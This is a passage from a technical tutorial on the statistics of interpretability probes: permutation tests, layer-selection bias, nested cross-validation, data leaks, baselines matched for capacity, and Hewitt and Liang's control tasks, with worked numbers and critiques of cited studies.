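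If all the items in a group have the same label, as paraphrases of one statement do, shuffling within the group changes nothing, so the shuffle must move labels between whole groups. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, tested this on simulated brain scans that contained no signal. The scans came in blocks, each with a single label, and scans close in time resembled each other. When the researchers shuffled individual labels, far more than 5% of the datasets came out as significant at the 5% level. Shuffling whole blocks brought the rate down to 5%.

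With very few groups, the test cannot give a small p-value, however good the probe is. If there are six groups, three with each label, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels everywhere usually leaves the accuracy unchanged, so at least two of the 20 assignments match the real score and p cannot fall below 0.10.

Step 3 has to include the tuning because tuning gives a procedure extra chances to score well by luck. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease* repeats feature selection and tuning in each of 1,000 shuffles. To save computing time, *EMFE* (2026), a study of malaria cell images, instead kept the settings that had done best on the real labels. This shortcut is harmless if the settings hardly affect the score, but otherwise it can make the chance level too low.

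The binomial threshold is sufficient when a finished probe is scored once on independent, balanced test items. A permutation test is better when the score comes from cross-validation, when items are related, or when the layer was chosen using the same data. On independent noise, Combrisson and Jerbi found that the two methods gave similar thresholds, with the permutation test slightly stricter for small samples. On real data, the two can disagree in either direction. *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies* (Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues, 2014) applied both to recordings from 16 patients with disorders of consciousness. Three passed the binomial test, but only one passed the permutation test. In a second experiment, on Parkinson's disease, the result was significant by the permutation test but not by the binomial test.

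Control tasks also use random labels, but they measure how much a probe can memorise, while a permutation test checks only whether the labels and activations are related.

### The cost of picking the best layer

Suppose a researcher scores a probe at each of a network's 32 layers on 100 test items, and none of the layers carries any signal. Each accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 32 independent normal values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so if the layers are independent, the best one averages about 60%. The best layer reaches the threshold of 59 correct about 77% of the time, compared with 4.4% for a single layer. Keeping the chance of a false success below 5% across all 32 layers would require a threshold of 66.

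Selecting the best layer also inflates scores when the probes perform above chance. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best would score about 88% on average.

Neighbouring layers in a real network have similar activations, and their probes tend to be right on the same items. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the expected gain from choosing the best layer is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With ρ = 0.5, the best of the 32 signal-free layers averages about 57%, and with ρ = 0.9 about 53%. A threshold of 66 is then too strict, but the correct one is hard to calculate because nobody knows the correlations in advance. A permutation test avoids this problem by picking the best layer again in every shuffle, so the best scores from the shuffles reflect the same correlations as the real best score.

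Varoquaux measured this effect in brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other session so that no classifier should do better than chance, then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%. Selecting the best result can therefore inflate accuracy when data are scarce, even if the combinations are closely related, as these were.

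### Nested cross-validation

A single untouched test set avoids the selection bias, but it uses up labelled examples. Nested cross-validation uses every example both to choose the layer and penalty and to measure accuracy, in different folds.

For example, suppose there are 500 labelled statements, 32 layers and 10 penalties. The outer loop divides the statements into five folds of 100 and sets one aside. The inner loop divides the other 400 into five folds of 80 and uses ordinary cross-validation to compare all 320 combinations of layer and penalty. The outer loop then trains a probe with the best combination on all 400 statements and scores it once on the 100 set aside.

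The researcher repeats these steps for the other four outer folds and averages the five outer scores. Reporting the best inner score instead would bring back the bias, as Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix point out for classifiers with a tuning parameter.

The average accuracy across the five outer folds describes the whole procedure, including how it selects a layer, rather than any one probe. The procedure may well select a different layer in each fold. If those layers are far apart, the data do not support a claim that one particular layer is best, even when the average accuracy is high. Nested cross-validation also does not make the sample larger, so Varoquaux's error bars still apply.

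This example needs 5 × (5 × 320 + 1) = 8,005 probe fits, and a permutation test with 999 shuffles raises that to about 8 million. Ridge probes make this manageable because the slowest part of the fit, a matrix decomposition, depends only on the activations. If the folds stay the same in every shuffle, one decomposition for each layer and training set can be reused for all ten penalties and all the shuffles. The example then needs only 960 decompositions, and the language model has to process each statement only once.

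### Leaks between training and test data

Related items on both sides of the split are probably the most common leak in probing datasets, which often consist of templates, paraphrases and contrast pairs. Suppose 20% of the test statements have a near-duplicate with the same label in the training set. A probe that has memorised its training set gets those right and guesses the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% even on meaningless labels. Schreiber and Krekelberg's classifier scored well above 50% on signal-free scans when they split individual scans at random, because a test scan often had a near-copy with the same label in the training set. The average returned to 50% when they kept each block on one side of the split.

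A researcher can check for this leak by splitting the data by group instead of by item. If accuracy falls, the probe was probably relying on the related items, although unfamiliar topics may also make the new test harder. A permutation test that moves labels between whole groups gives clearer evidence, because the shuffled scores centre above 50% if the original split leaks.

Selecting features before the split can distort the accuracy estimate even more. For example, a dataset might have 100 examples with random labels and 4,096 coordinates of pure noise. A researcher uses all 100 examples to find the 20 coordinates that differ most between the classes, then cross-validates a difference-in-means probe on those 20. By luck, the selected coordinates differ between the classes by about three standard errors, and the test items helped produce those differences. The cross-validated accuracy is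 about 90%, but it returns to 50% if the researcher picks the 20 coordinates afresh from each training set. The same problem arises whenever someone uses all the labels to pick neurons, layers or token positions. A permutation test exposes the leak only if it repeats the selection in every shuffle, in which case the shuffled scores centre far above 50%.

Testing on new data can also reveal inflated scores. Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, trained a classifier to tell from brain recordings whether a person was viewing a face or a scene. They ranked the features on the whole development set and chose the number of features and other settings by cross-validated accuracy. The final classifier scored 75% in cross-validation, 69% on later recordings from some of the same people and 64% on new people. This selection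 may explain part of the drop, but differences between sessions and between people probably contributed too.

### Accuracy below chance

Some probes score far below 50%, which looks paradoxical. In an online forum discussion about whether language models represent XORs (whether exactly one of two properties holds), one participant had trained logistic probes on LLaMA-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, and on a copy with shuffled weights. The data were two sets of about 1,500 statements about cities, one plain and one negated. The participant used a random 80% of each set for training and the rest for testing. Some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%.

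The likely cause was that the dataset had equal numbers of true and false statements, even within topics. Suppose it contains ten statements about India, five of them true. If the random split puts all five true statements and three false ones in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to label statements about India "true" then gets both wrong. Averaged over all possible splits of eight and two, a probe that predicts each country's majority label from the training set is right only 28% of the time.

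The test labels here depend on the training labels, as may also have happened with the shared subjects in CounterFact. In the forum case, scores were no longer far below chance when the participant switched to 10,000 generated texts. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) also discusses below-chance rates in data with few samples and small effects.

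Keeping all statements about a country on the same side of the split removes this effect. Another participant suggested drawing the training and test sets with replacement, which also breaks the dependence but lets some statements appear in both. Reversing the probe's predictions and reporting 72% instead of 28% would be a mistake, because the pattern comes from the split and will not carry over to new statements. A permutation test that shuffles labels within each country accounts for the effect correctly, because its chance level drops below 50% along with the real score.

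### Comparing two probes on the same items

Two probes scored on the same test items get many of the same items right or wrong, so they should be compared item by item. Suppose probe A gets 82 of 100 items right and probe B gets 75. Both are right on 71 and both are wrong on 14, which leaves 11 that only A gets right and 4 that only B gets right. If the probes were equally good, each of these 15 items would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4, in either direction, would be 0.12. This seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence that A is better. With 400 items in the same proportions, the split would be 44 to 16 and the probability below 0.001.

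This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which works for accuracy. A paired bootstrap works for accuracy, AUROC and other scores. It draws 100 items from the test set at random with replacement, keeps both probes' outputs for each item together, and computes the difference between the two scores. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. For probes A and B, the interval runs from about 0 to 15 points. If the items come in groups, the bootstrap should draw whole groups.

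Both methods treat the two trained probes as fixed, so they leave out the variation that a different training set would cause. A claim that one representation is generally better than another also needs repeated training on different samples. *EMFE* compares models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on their scores in matching folds. That test assumes that the differences are independent, which they are not when training sets overlap. *EMFE* itself rejects a t-test against chance for this reason.

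The size of a difference can mislead when the test sets are small. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, reanalysed a large comparison of methods for predicting the activity of drug molecules. On one dataset with 30 to 35 test molecules per fold, a support vector machine had an average AUROC of 0.67 and a neural network had 0.57, but the 95% interval for the network's score in one fold ran from 0.035 to 0.94. A much larger dataset gave much stronger evidence that the support vector machine was better, even though the averages were 0.929 and 0.900, because it won in every fold and the intervals were narrow.

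## Choosing a baseline and giving it the same capacity as the probe

A paired test can show that one probe outperforms another, but what that result means depends on the inputs and capacity the weaker probe had. A good baseline is identical to the probe except that it lacks the one thing the claim is about.

| Claim | Baseline | What changes | What stays the same | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
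| The score does not come from memorised examples | Random labels | The labels | Activations, frequency of each label, probe, tuning | The probe does as well on meaningless labels, so its score is not evidence about the property |
| Training put the information in the activations | Untrained network, or other random features of the input | The network's weights, or the whole map from input to features | Inputs, labels, splits, probe, tuning | The input and an unlearned map are enough for this score |
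| The property lies along one particular direction | Random directions | The direction of projection | Activations, labels, scoring | Arbitrary directions separate the classes as well |
| The activations hold more than the wording gives away | Text-only classifier | Word or character counts replace the activations | Inputs, labels, splits, kind of classifier | Surface cues are enough for this score, whether or not the probe uses them |

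A tie means the confidence interval for the paired difference is narrow and contains zero. If the interval is wide, the test set is too small to decide.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how large a result appears. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that sorted descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. When trained on shuffled labels, the probe scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. A classifier that used only the words reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer, reached 54.5%. The original probe therefore beats the shuffled-label baseline by 53 points but the two text baselines by only about nine, and only those nine points could come from the model's layers.

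### What each baseline can test

Shuffling the labels is a common control, but it often tests less than researchers assume. Any probe scores at chance on held-out examples with independent random labels, however much it can memorise. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that three-class probes on 13 language models averaged 33.2% accuracy after shuffling, and concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels, but this is the chance accuracy expected of any probe. The result is still a useful check for leaks and class imbalance. A test of memorisation needs random labels that recur in the test set, as in a control task, so that memorising them raises the probe's accuracy.

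The untrained network is the right baseline for claims about training, but researchers sometimes use it for other claims. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) used probes to predict a text's category from the activations of Mistral-7B, with a randomly weighted copy of the model as the baseline. It argues that beating this baseline would mean the probes do not rely on spurious correlation. That doesn't follow, because training on text can make a network much better at representing superficial cues, such as the vocabulary typical of a genre, and a probe could beat the untrained network by reading those cues. A text-only classifier would be a better test.

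Random features also differ from random vectors, because an untrained network computes its features from the input text. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) replaces each embedding from BERT, an early language model, with Gaussian noise of the same dimension and overall variance. These vectors don't depend on the input, so no probe can use them to predict a new example's label. If a probe does better on the embeddings than on the noise, the embeddings carry some information about the label, which is already likely if the text does.

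Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, used both kinds of control to study sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of feature directions. They measured how much the features interfere with one another when read out linearly, relative to a theoretical minimum of 1. Random dictionaries of the same shape scored 1.0000 to 1.0005, while 40 published dictionaries scored 1.0055 to 1.2018. To check whether the excess came from the way autoencoders are fitted, they trained autoencoders by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of a model. These scored only 1.0038 to 1.0065, so most of the excess in the trained model came from what the model had learned. The random dictionaries could not have shown this because they had not been fitted to anything.

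Heidari and colleagues drew ten random directions per layer in each of their six models and found an AUROC near 0.5 everywhere. The average has to be near 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The scores also varied little between draws, which is the informative result. A stricter test takes the best of many random directions.

Even a probe that clearly beats random directions may not have found the only direction that separates the classes well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. A single feature from a dictionary estimated on other data reached 0.895, although its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the probe's.

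Another baseline is a random projection onto many directions at once. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one to compress each hidden state to 64 random combinations of its coordinates. Because these can keep much of the original information, the comparison is a test of compression rather than a chance level, as the paper notes. A tie would mean that the property survives the compression.

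A text-only classifier can come very close to a probe's performance. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier on weighted word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. The margin also depends on the dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set of prompts, which the probes had not been trained on.

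The text classifier should receive all the text that could have influenced the activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a prompt-only classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, and substantially afterwards. By then, the model's written reasoning could also have influenced the activations. The larger gap shows that the prompt alone does not reveal the decision, but a classifier that also received the reasoning might do as well as the probes.

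What a baseline preserves can also change its score. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) predicted sentence length from random vectors instead of sentence embeddings. Completely random vectors gave an AUROC of 0.500, but random vectors with the same norms as the original embeddings gave 0.548, because the norm carries information about sentence length. The same can happen with random labels. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) describes an attempt to predict random properties of words from BERT vectors. Scores were higher when each word kept its original number of properties than when the property matrix was entirely random, although BERT could not have encoded either.

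### A checklist for matched capacity

A baseline has matched capacity if it gets the same opportunities to fit the labels as the probe. In practice, this means that the researcher should:

1. Use the same examples and the same splits for both, so that paired tests apply.
2. Give both the same input dimension. Klubička and Kelleher point out that a different dimension changes the chance of finding a hyperplane that separates the sample by luck.
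3. Apply the same preprocessing, with each feature set's means and standard deviations computed from its own training examples.
4. Use the same family of probe.
5. Search the same range of penalties, separately for each feature set, and widen the range if the best value lies at its edge.
6. Try the same number of layers, random seeds and other variants.
7. Pick the best variant by the same rule, without looking at the test set.

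Text classifiers can't meet every condition, since they have no layers and their dimension depends on the vocabulary. They can still use the same splits, probe family and selection rule as the probe. Tsatsos used logistic regression for both and chose the probe's layer within the training groups. He also tried four kinds of text input and compared the probe with the best of them, which if anything favours the baseline.

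Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, show how to compare methods when one side has many variants. They tried ten settings for each of five standard probing methods on 113 datasets, picked the best method for each dataset by its validation score and reported that method's test score. They then added probes on sparse autoencoder features to the options and repeated the selection. The new probes had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. They warn that choosing the best of many autoencoders by test score could have made the autoencoder probes look better than the standard methods.

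### Why an equal penalty is not equal capacity

Two ridge probes with the same input dimension and the same penalty can still have very different capacities. Let H be the N × d matrix of training activations and y the vector of training labels. The probe's predictions for its own training examples are

$$\hat y=Sy,\qquad S=H(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top,$$

so each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The diagonal entry $S_{ii}$ is the amount by which the prediction for example i moves when its own label moves by 1. The sum of these entries is the probe's effective degrees of freedom:

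$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda)=\sum_i S_{ii}=\sum_i\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\lambda}.$$

Here $s_i$ are the singular values of H, and $s_i^2$ is the total squared projection of the training examples onto the i-th principal direction. Each term lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the label pattern along that direction that the probe reproduces. Without a penalty, every direction with any variance counts as 1, so an unpenalized probe fitted on m principal components has m degrees of freedom. The total can't exceed N or d, as *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) notes. The definition also covers some other kinds of probe. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) gives N/k for a probe that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours.

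This formula uses the sum of the squared errors. Software that uses their average needs a λ that is N times smaller for the same fit. Researchers who enlarge the training set should also check which convention applies. When Gao and colleagues refitted their probes on the training and validation data together, they reduced λ in proportion to the larger sample, which kept the total penalty the same.

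The compact and diffuse representations hold the same signal amid 16 and 4,096 dimensions of noise, respectively. With N = 100 and λ = 100, $s_i^2$ in the compact representation is about 100 along each of the 16 noisy directions and almost zero elsewhere. Each of the 16 terms is about 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so the probe has about 8 effective degrees of freedom. In the diffuse representation, the 100 examples span 100 directions, and $s_i^2$ is about 4,096 along each. Each term is about 4,096/4,196 = 0.98, so the probe has about 98 effective degrees of freedom and nearly reproduces its training labels. Reducing these to 8 would require a λ of about 47,000.

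Raising the penalty that far hardly changes the diffuse probe's accuracy. Because its singular values are all similar, the larger penalty makes the weights about 12 times smaller but barely changes their direction. Held-out accuracy stays at about 56%, compared with 82% for the compact probe. The diffuse probe would also still fit nearly all of 100 random training labels, because its predictions would have the right signs even though they would be only about 0.08 times the labels. The compact probe, which also has 8 degrees of freedom, would fit only about two thirds. Equal degrees of freedom therefore equalise how far the predictions follow the labels on average, but not how many labels a classifier can memorise.

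In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) give an example of models that differ in capacity despite having the same nominal input dimension and penalty. They trained a ridge-penalised linear model on Fourier features to subtract two numbers modulo 97, using 3,763 training pairs. With all 4,225 Fourier modes active, its best held-out accuracy was 18.5%. Setting all but 1,089 modes to zero raised it to 100%. Kam and colleagues caution that even the number of active modes is only a proxy for capacity, because accuracy also depends on how the training data's variance lines up with the target.

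Default settings can cause a similar mismatch between activations and text. Tsatsos fitted both the probe and the text classifier with C = 1, the default penalty setting in the scikit-learn library. If the text vectors had length 1, also the library's default, the text classifier had at most about one effective degree of freedom for every five training prompts, by the usual approximation for logistic regression. The standardised activations had an average squared length of d, which was at least 3,584, so the same setting restrained the probe far less. Some of the probe's advantage could come from this difference, and tuning both classifiers on the training groups would show how much.

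### Equal degrees of freedom or separate tuning

A researcher can match capacity by choosing the penalties so that both probes have the same degrees of freedom, or by tuning each probe's penalty separately on validation data. Both methods are defensible, but they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a trained network's signal lies in a few strong directions, while an untrained network's signal is spread over 60 weaker ones. With 8 degrees of freedom each, the probe on the trained network would perform clearly better. With separate tuning, the probe on the untrained network could use a weaker penalty and perhaps perform as well.

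Comparing probes with equal degrees of freedom shows which features predict better when the probes are equally free to fit their training labels. This is the right comparison if a critic suspects that a score comes from the probe's flexibility, or if the claim is that training made a property easy to read with a simple probe. But a single value may suit one feature set and handicap the other, so a researcher who picks only one value can influence which one scores better.

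Tuning the penalty separately for each feature set measures how well this kind of probe can predict from each set with the examples available. It is the better default for claims about what training added, because a baseline with an unsuitable penalty is too easy to beat, as Kutluozen and colleagues found with an untrained vision model. Its main weakness is noise. With 100 examples, several penalties may have nearly the same validation score, so the choice among them is partly luck. Using the same validation folds for both feature sets and repeating the search over several splits reduces this problem. Reporting the degrees of freedom at each chosen penalty shows whether one feature set needed a much more flexible probe.

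Neither method corrects for a shortage of examples, so the compact representation still outperforms the diffuse one at N = 100 under both.

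## Testing the probe on random labels

Unlike effective degrees of freedom, a control task measures how well a probe can memorise labels. It keeps the activations and the probe but replaces the real labels with random ones that are consistent across the dataset. The researcher invents these labels after the network is trained, so the network cannot have learned them, and a probe that predicts them on held-out examples must have memorised them.

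### How a control task works

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes that predict a property of each word in a sentence. One of its tasks was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags for categories such as singular noun or adjective. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary, choosing each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the training and test sentences is labelled an adverb, whatever its role in the sentence. A probe can solve this task only by identifying each word from its activations and memorising the word's tag.

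Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 39,832 training sentences. Their second task was to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. In the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: its parent is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

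| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The bilinear probe is the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words. The paper's discussion reports a selectivity of 16.7 for it, but that figure comes from a version trained with dropout, which randomly blanks out inputs.

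On part-of-speech tagging, the two probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the hidden layer raises control accuracy by more than 21 points. The larger probe's 97.3% on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have reached much of it by memorising each word's usual tag. The linear probe can also memorise, as its 71.2% control accuracy shows.

The larger probe also often mistagged words like "Systems" in a company name as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe had enough capacity to combine two cues, the plural ending and the proper name, into a category that the network itself may not represent.

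The results for grammatical parents are harder to interpret because the hidden layer improved real accuracy by 3.3 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax, so one might accept lower selectivity to obtain it. The negative selectivity means that three arbitrary rules were slightly easier to learn than English grammar, not that ELMo lacks syntax. Selectivity depends on the difficulty of the control task, so its values are not comparable across tasks.

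### Why a probe can predict random labels on new text

In a control task, a word that occurs in both the training and test sets has the same label in both, so the test labels depend on the training labels. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. For example, if 95% of test words also occur in training and the probe guesses 15% of the others correctly, its accuracy can be at most about 96%. A probe can get close to this limit without memorising the whole vocabulary, since a small number of common words makes up most of any text.

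Most datasets for truth or deception probes contain a few hundred distinct statements or prompts. If a researcher gives each statement its own random label, the training labels don't help predict the test labels, and control accuracy falls to 50% for every probe. Selectivity is then the accuracy on the real labels minus 50 points. A truth probe with 95% held-out accuracy would have a selectivity of 45 points whether it had 4,096 weights or a million, so the high value would not be evidence against memorisation.

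This mistake is easy to make. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, randomly assigned an answer from A to D to each question in a visual benchmark. It found selectivities above 25 points and concluded that the probes' success was not an artefact of the kind of probe. But it used five-fold cross-validation, so unless questions repeat, any probe's expected control accuracy was 25%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs but omits the condition that the labels recur.

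### Building a control task for a small dataset

Even when no statement occurs twice, a dataset usually has some other feature that repeats, such as a country, a sentence template, a topic or a position in the text. The researcher can assign a random label to each value of that feature.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had language models reason step by step and stored the activations at each token of the reasoning. They inserted these activations one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, then used a linear probe to predict which ones would lead the model to the right answer. On questions the probe had not seen, its average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

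Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The same positions recur across chains of reasoning, even when the question is new. To test for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so the probes could memorise positions to some extent.

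A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so the labels no longer matched the questions. The AUROC was 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen. Because each position kept its true success rate, these scores are the better estimate of how much position contributed to the real score. Both controls reused the penalty that had worked best for the real labels, and tuning it separately might have raised their scores somewhat.

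The same approach works for a truth dataset. Suppose it has 1,000 statements, ten about each of 100 countries, and a random split puts 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. The researcher draws "true" or "false" at random for each country, gives that label to all ten of its statements, and trains and tunes the probe as before. Nearly every test statement is about a country that also occurs in training, so control accuracy could approach 100%.

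A single draw of random labels can be unrepresentative, especially with few groups. If the dataset has only ten templates, the labels may happen to match a real pattern, such as the difference between plain and negated statements. It is better to repeat the control with perhaps 20 draws and report the average and range. A probe can also memorise labels for ten templates more easily than for 100 countries, so the researcher has to report which feature determines the labels.

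Before building the control, the researcher should check whether memorising countries could help on the real task. A simple check is to predict each test statement's label from the most common training label for its country. If 90% of the statements about each country have the same label, this rule is about 90% accurate, and a probe that memorises countries could do as well. If half the statements about every country are true, memorising countries is useless or, with a random split, harmful. A high control accuracy would then show that the probe can memorise countries, but not that doing so helped it on the real task. The same is true if the real evaluation puts all statements about a country in either the training set or the test set, because the probe is then never tested on a country it memorised.

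*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, argues for two reasons that control tasks do not apply to its probes. The first is that a token's identity gives a probe no basis for the count. This is right if the test words are new to the probe, but a word's letters never change, so a probe could memorise the counts of words that appear in both the training and test sets. The second is that a single linear layer can memorise very little, yet Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned to predict 71.2% of random tags correctly.

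### Three controls that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the phrase "random baseline" for control tasks, for shuffled labels and for random input vectors. These detect different problems.

| Control | Labels | Inputs | Expected held-out accuracy | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | One random label for each word, country or other recurring feature | Real activations | From chance up to nearly 100%, depending on the probe | Capacity to memorise labels for that feature |
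| Shuffled labels | The real labels, reassigned at random to single examples | Real activations | Chance | Leaks and selection effects in the procedure |
| Random vectors | The real labels | New noise for each example | Chance, or the share of the largest class | Accuracy that comes from label frequencies alone |

With shuffled labels, only the training accuracy reflects a probe's capacity. Repeated many times, shuffling gives the permutation test.

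Klubička and Kelleher paired random vectors with the real labels of ten tasks about sentences, such as predicting the tense of the main verb. They retrained a small neural network 50 times on each task. When the random vectors had the same dimension as GloVe embeddings, an older kind of word vector, the average AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.501 on every task. This gave them a precise chance level for judging weak results. On a task that required detecting two swapped neighbouring words, real GloVe embeddings scored 0.502, which was not significantly different from noise. This makes sense because they had averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, and an average does not depend on word order.

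Drawing a new random vector for each example cannot show whether a probe memorises words, because the probe has no way to recognise a repeated word. If a researcher instead draws one random vector for each distinct word and reuses it at every occurrence, the vector identifies the word. The probe can then memorise the word's usual label, and the control becomes a random-feature baseline.

### A control task in a study of function vectors

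A function vector is a direction that, when added to a language model's activations, makes the model perform a particular task, such as naming a country's capital. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations to show which tokens they make most likely. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed function vectors for 12 tasks in six models. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model to correct answers even though the logit lens did not reveal those answers in the model's ordinary activations at any layer.

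To check whether the answers were present in another form, Nadaf trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, whose output could be any token in the model's vocabulary. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. Each task had 60 to 95 inputs, such as countries, and each input appeared in eight prompt templates. Nadaf trained on 80% of the inputs and tested on the rest, keeping all eight versions of an input in the same split. For the control task, each input got a random answer from the task's list, the same one in all eight templates. The answer counted as decodable if accuracy on the real task was at least 10% and selectivity was at least 5 points.

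The pairings of inputs with control labels recur here, but never across the split. A probe can memorise in training that "France" goes with "Lima", but "France" does not occur in the test set. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can guess from answer frequencies, not on how much it can memorise.

When the task was to name an object's typical colour, the probes scored 82% to 88% in all six models, but the control probes scored 88% to 99%. Scores were high because the task has only about eight colours, so ten guesses cover nearly all of them. The selectivity threshold kept Nadaf from reporting six false positives, although a baseline that always guesses the ten most common answers would also have exposed the problem.

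Of the ten combinations that the logit lens could not decode, five passed the threshold. The evidence is strong for some and weak for others. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, the probe identified the first letter of a word 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control probe. For capitals in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the scores were 11.8% and 0.7%. The test set for capitals had 144 prompts, made from 18 of the 90 countries with eight templates each, so 11.8% is 17 correct answers, which could all come from three countries. It was also the best score from 16 layers, and the layer was apparently chosen using the same test scores.

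Nadaf also compared the probes' training and test accuracy. Of 591 probes with at least 95% training accuracy, 165 generalised, with a test accuracy of at least 50%, and 426 (72%) collapsed to below 10%. Held-out accuracy is enough to reveal this failure without a control task. The 72% figure is uncertain because Nadaf counts the study's 1,272 probes inconsistently, and the 591 may include control probes, many of which would have collapsed by design.

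A collapse also does not prove that the activations lack the answer. In the base version of Gemma-2, the logit lens had the right capital among its top ten tokens for 93% of countries, while the probe scored 0%. This is probably because the probe has separate output weights for each token, so it can learn to predict a capital only from training examples with that capital as the answer. Nearly every country has a different capital, so most test answers never occurred in training. The same model's probes also scored 0% on Spanish translations, past tenses and plurals, where most answers are unique too.

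### Selectivity and word identity

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare two layers of ELMo. The linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but much more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it to predict parts of speech. If so, the small advantage in accuracy would not mean that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. The pattern is less clear for grammatical parents, where the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2).

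One objection to selectivity is that it falls whenever a representation preserves word identity, even if it represents the property just as well. In the comparison of layers, real accuracy was 0.6 points lower on layer 2, and the whole gain in selectivity came from control accuracy, which fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. A layer that had merely lost some information about word identity could produce the same result. Conversely, adding coordinates that identify the word to layer 2's activations would preserve all their information about parts of speech, but control accuracy would rise and selectivity would probably fall. Word identity is also legitimate evidence for a part of speech, since a word like "the" is nearly always a determiner.

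Selectivity can therefore mislead as a measure of what a network has learned. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used it to track 12 properties through the training of two open language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Selectivity stayed negative for two grammatical properties, one of them a word's depth in the parse tree, because the probes predicted random labels for words better than the real ones. The models may still have learned something about these properties. For some statistics about word frequency, where the score was R², selectivity exceeded 1. Since R² cannot be above 1, the control probe must have scored below 0, which is worse than always predicting the mean, and this inflated the apparent success on the real task.

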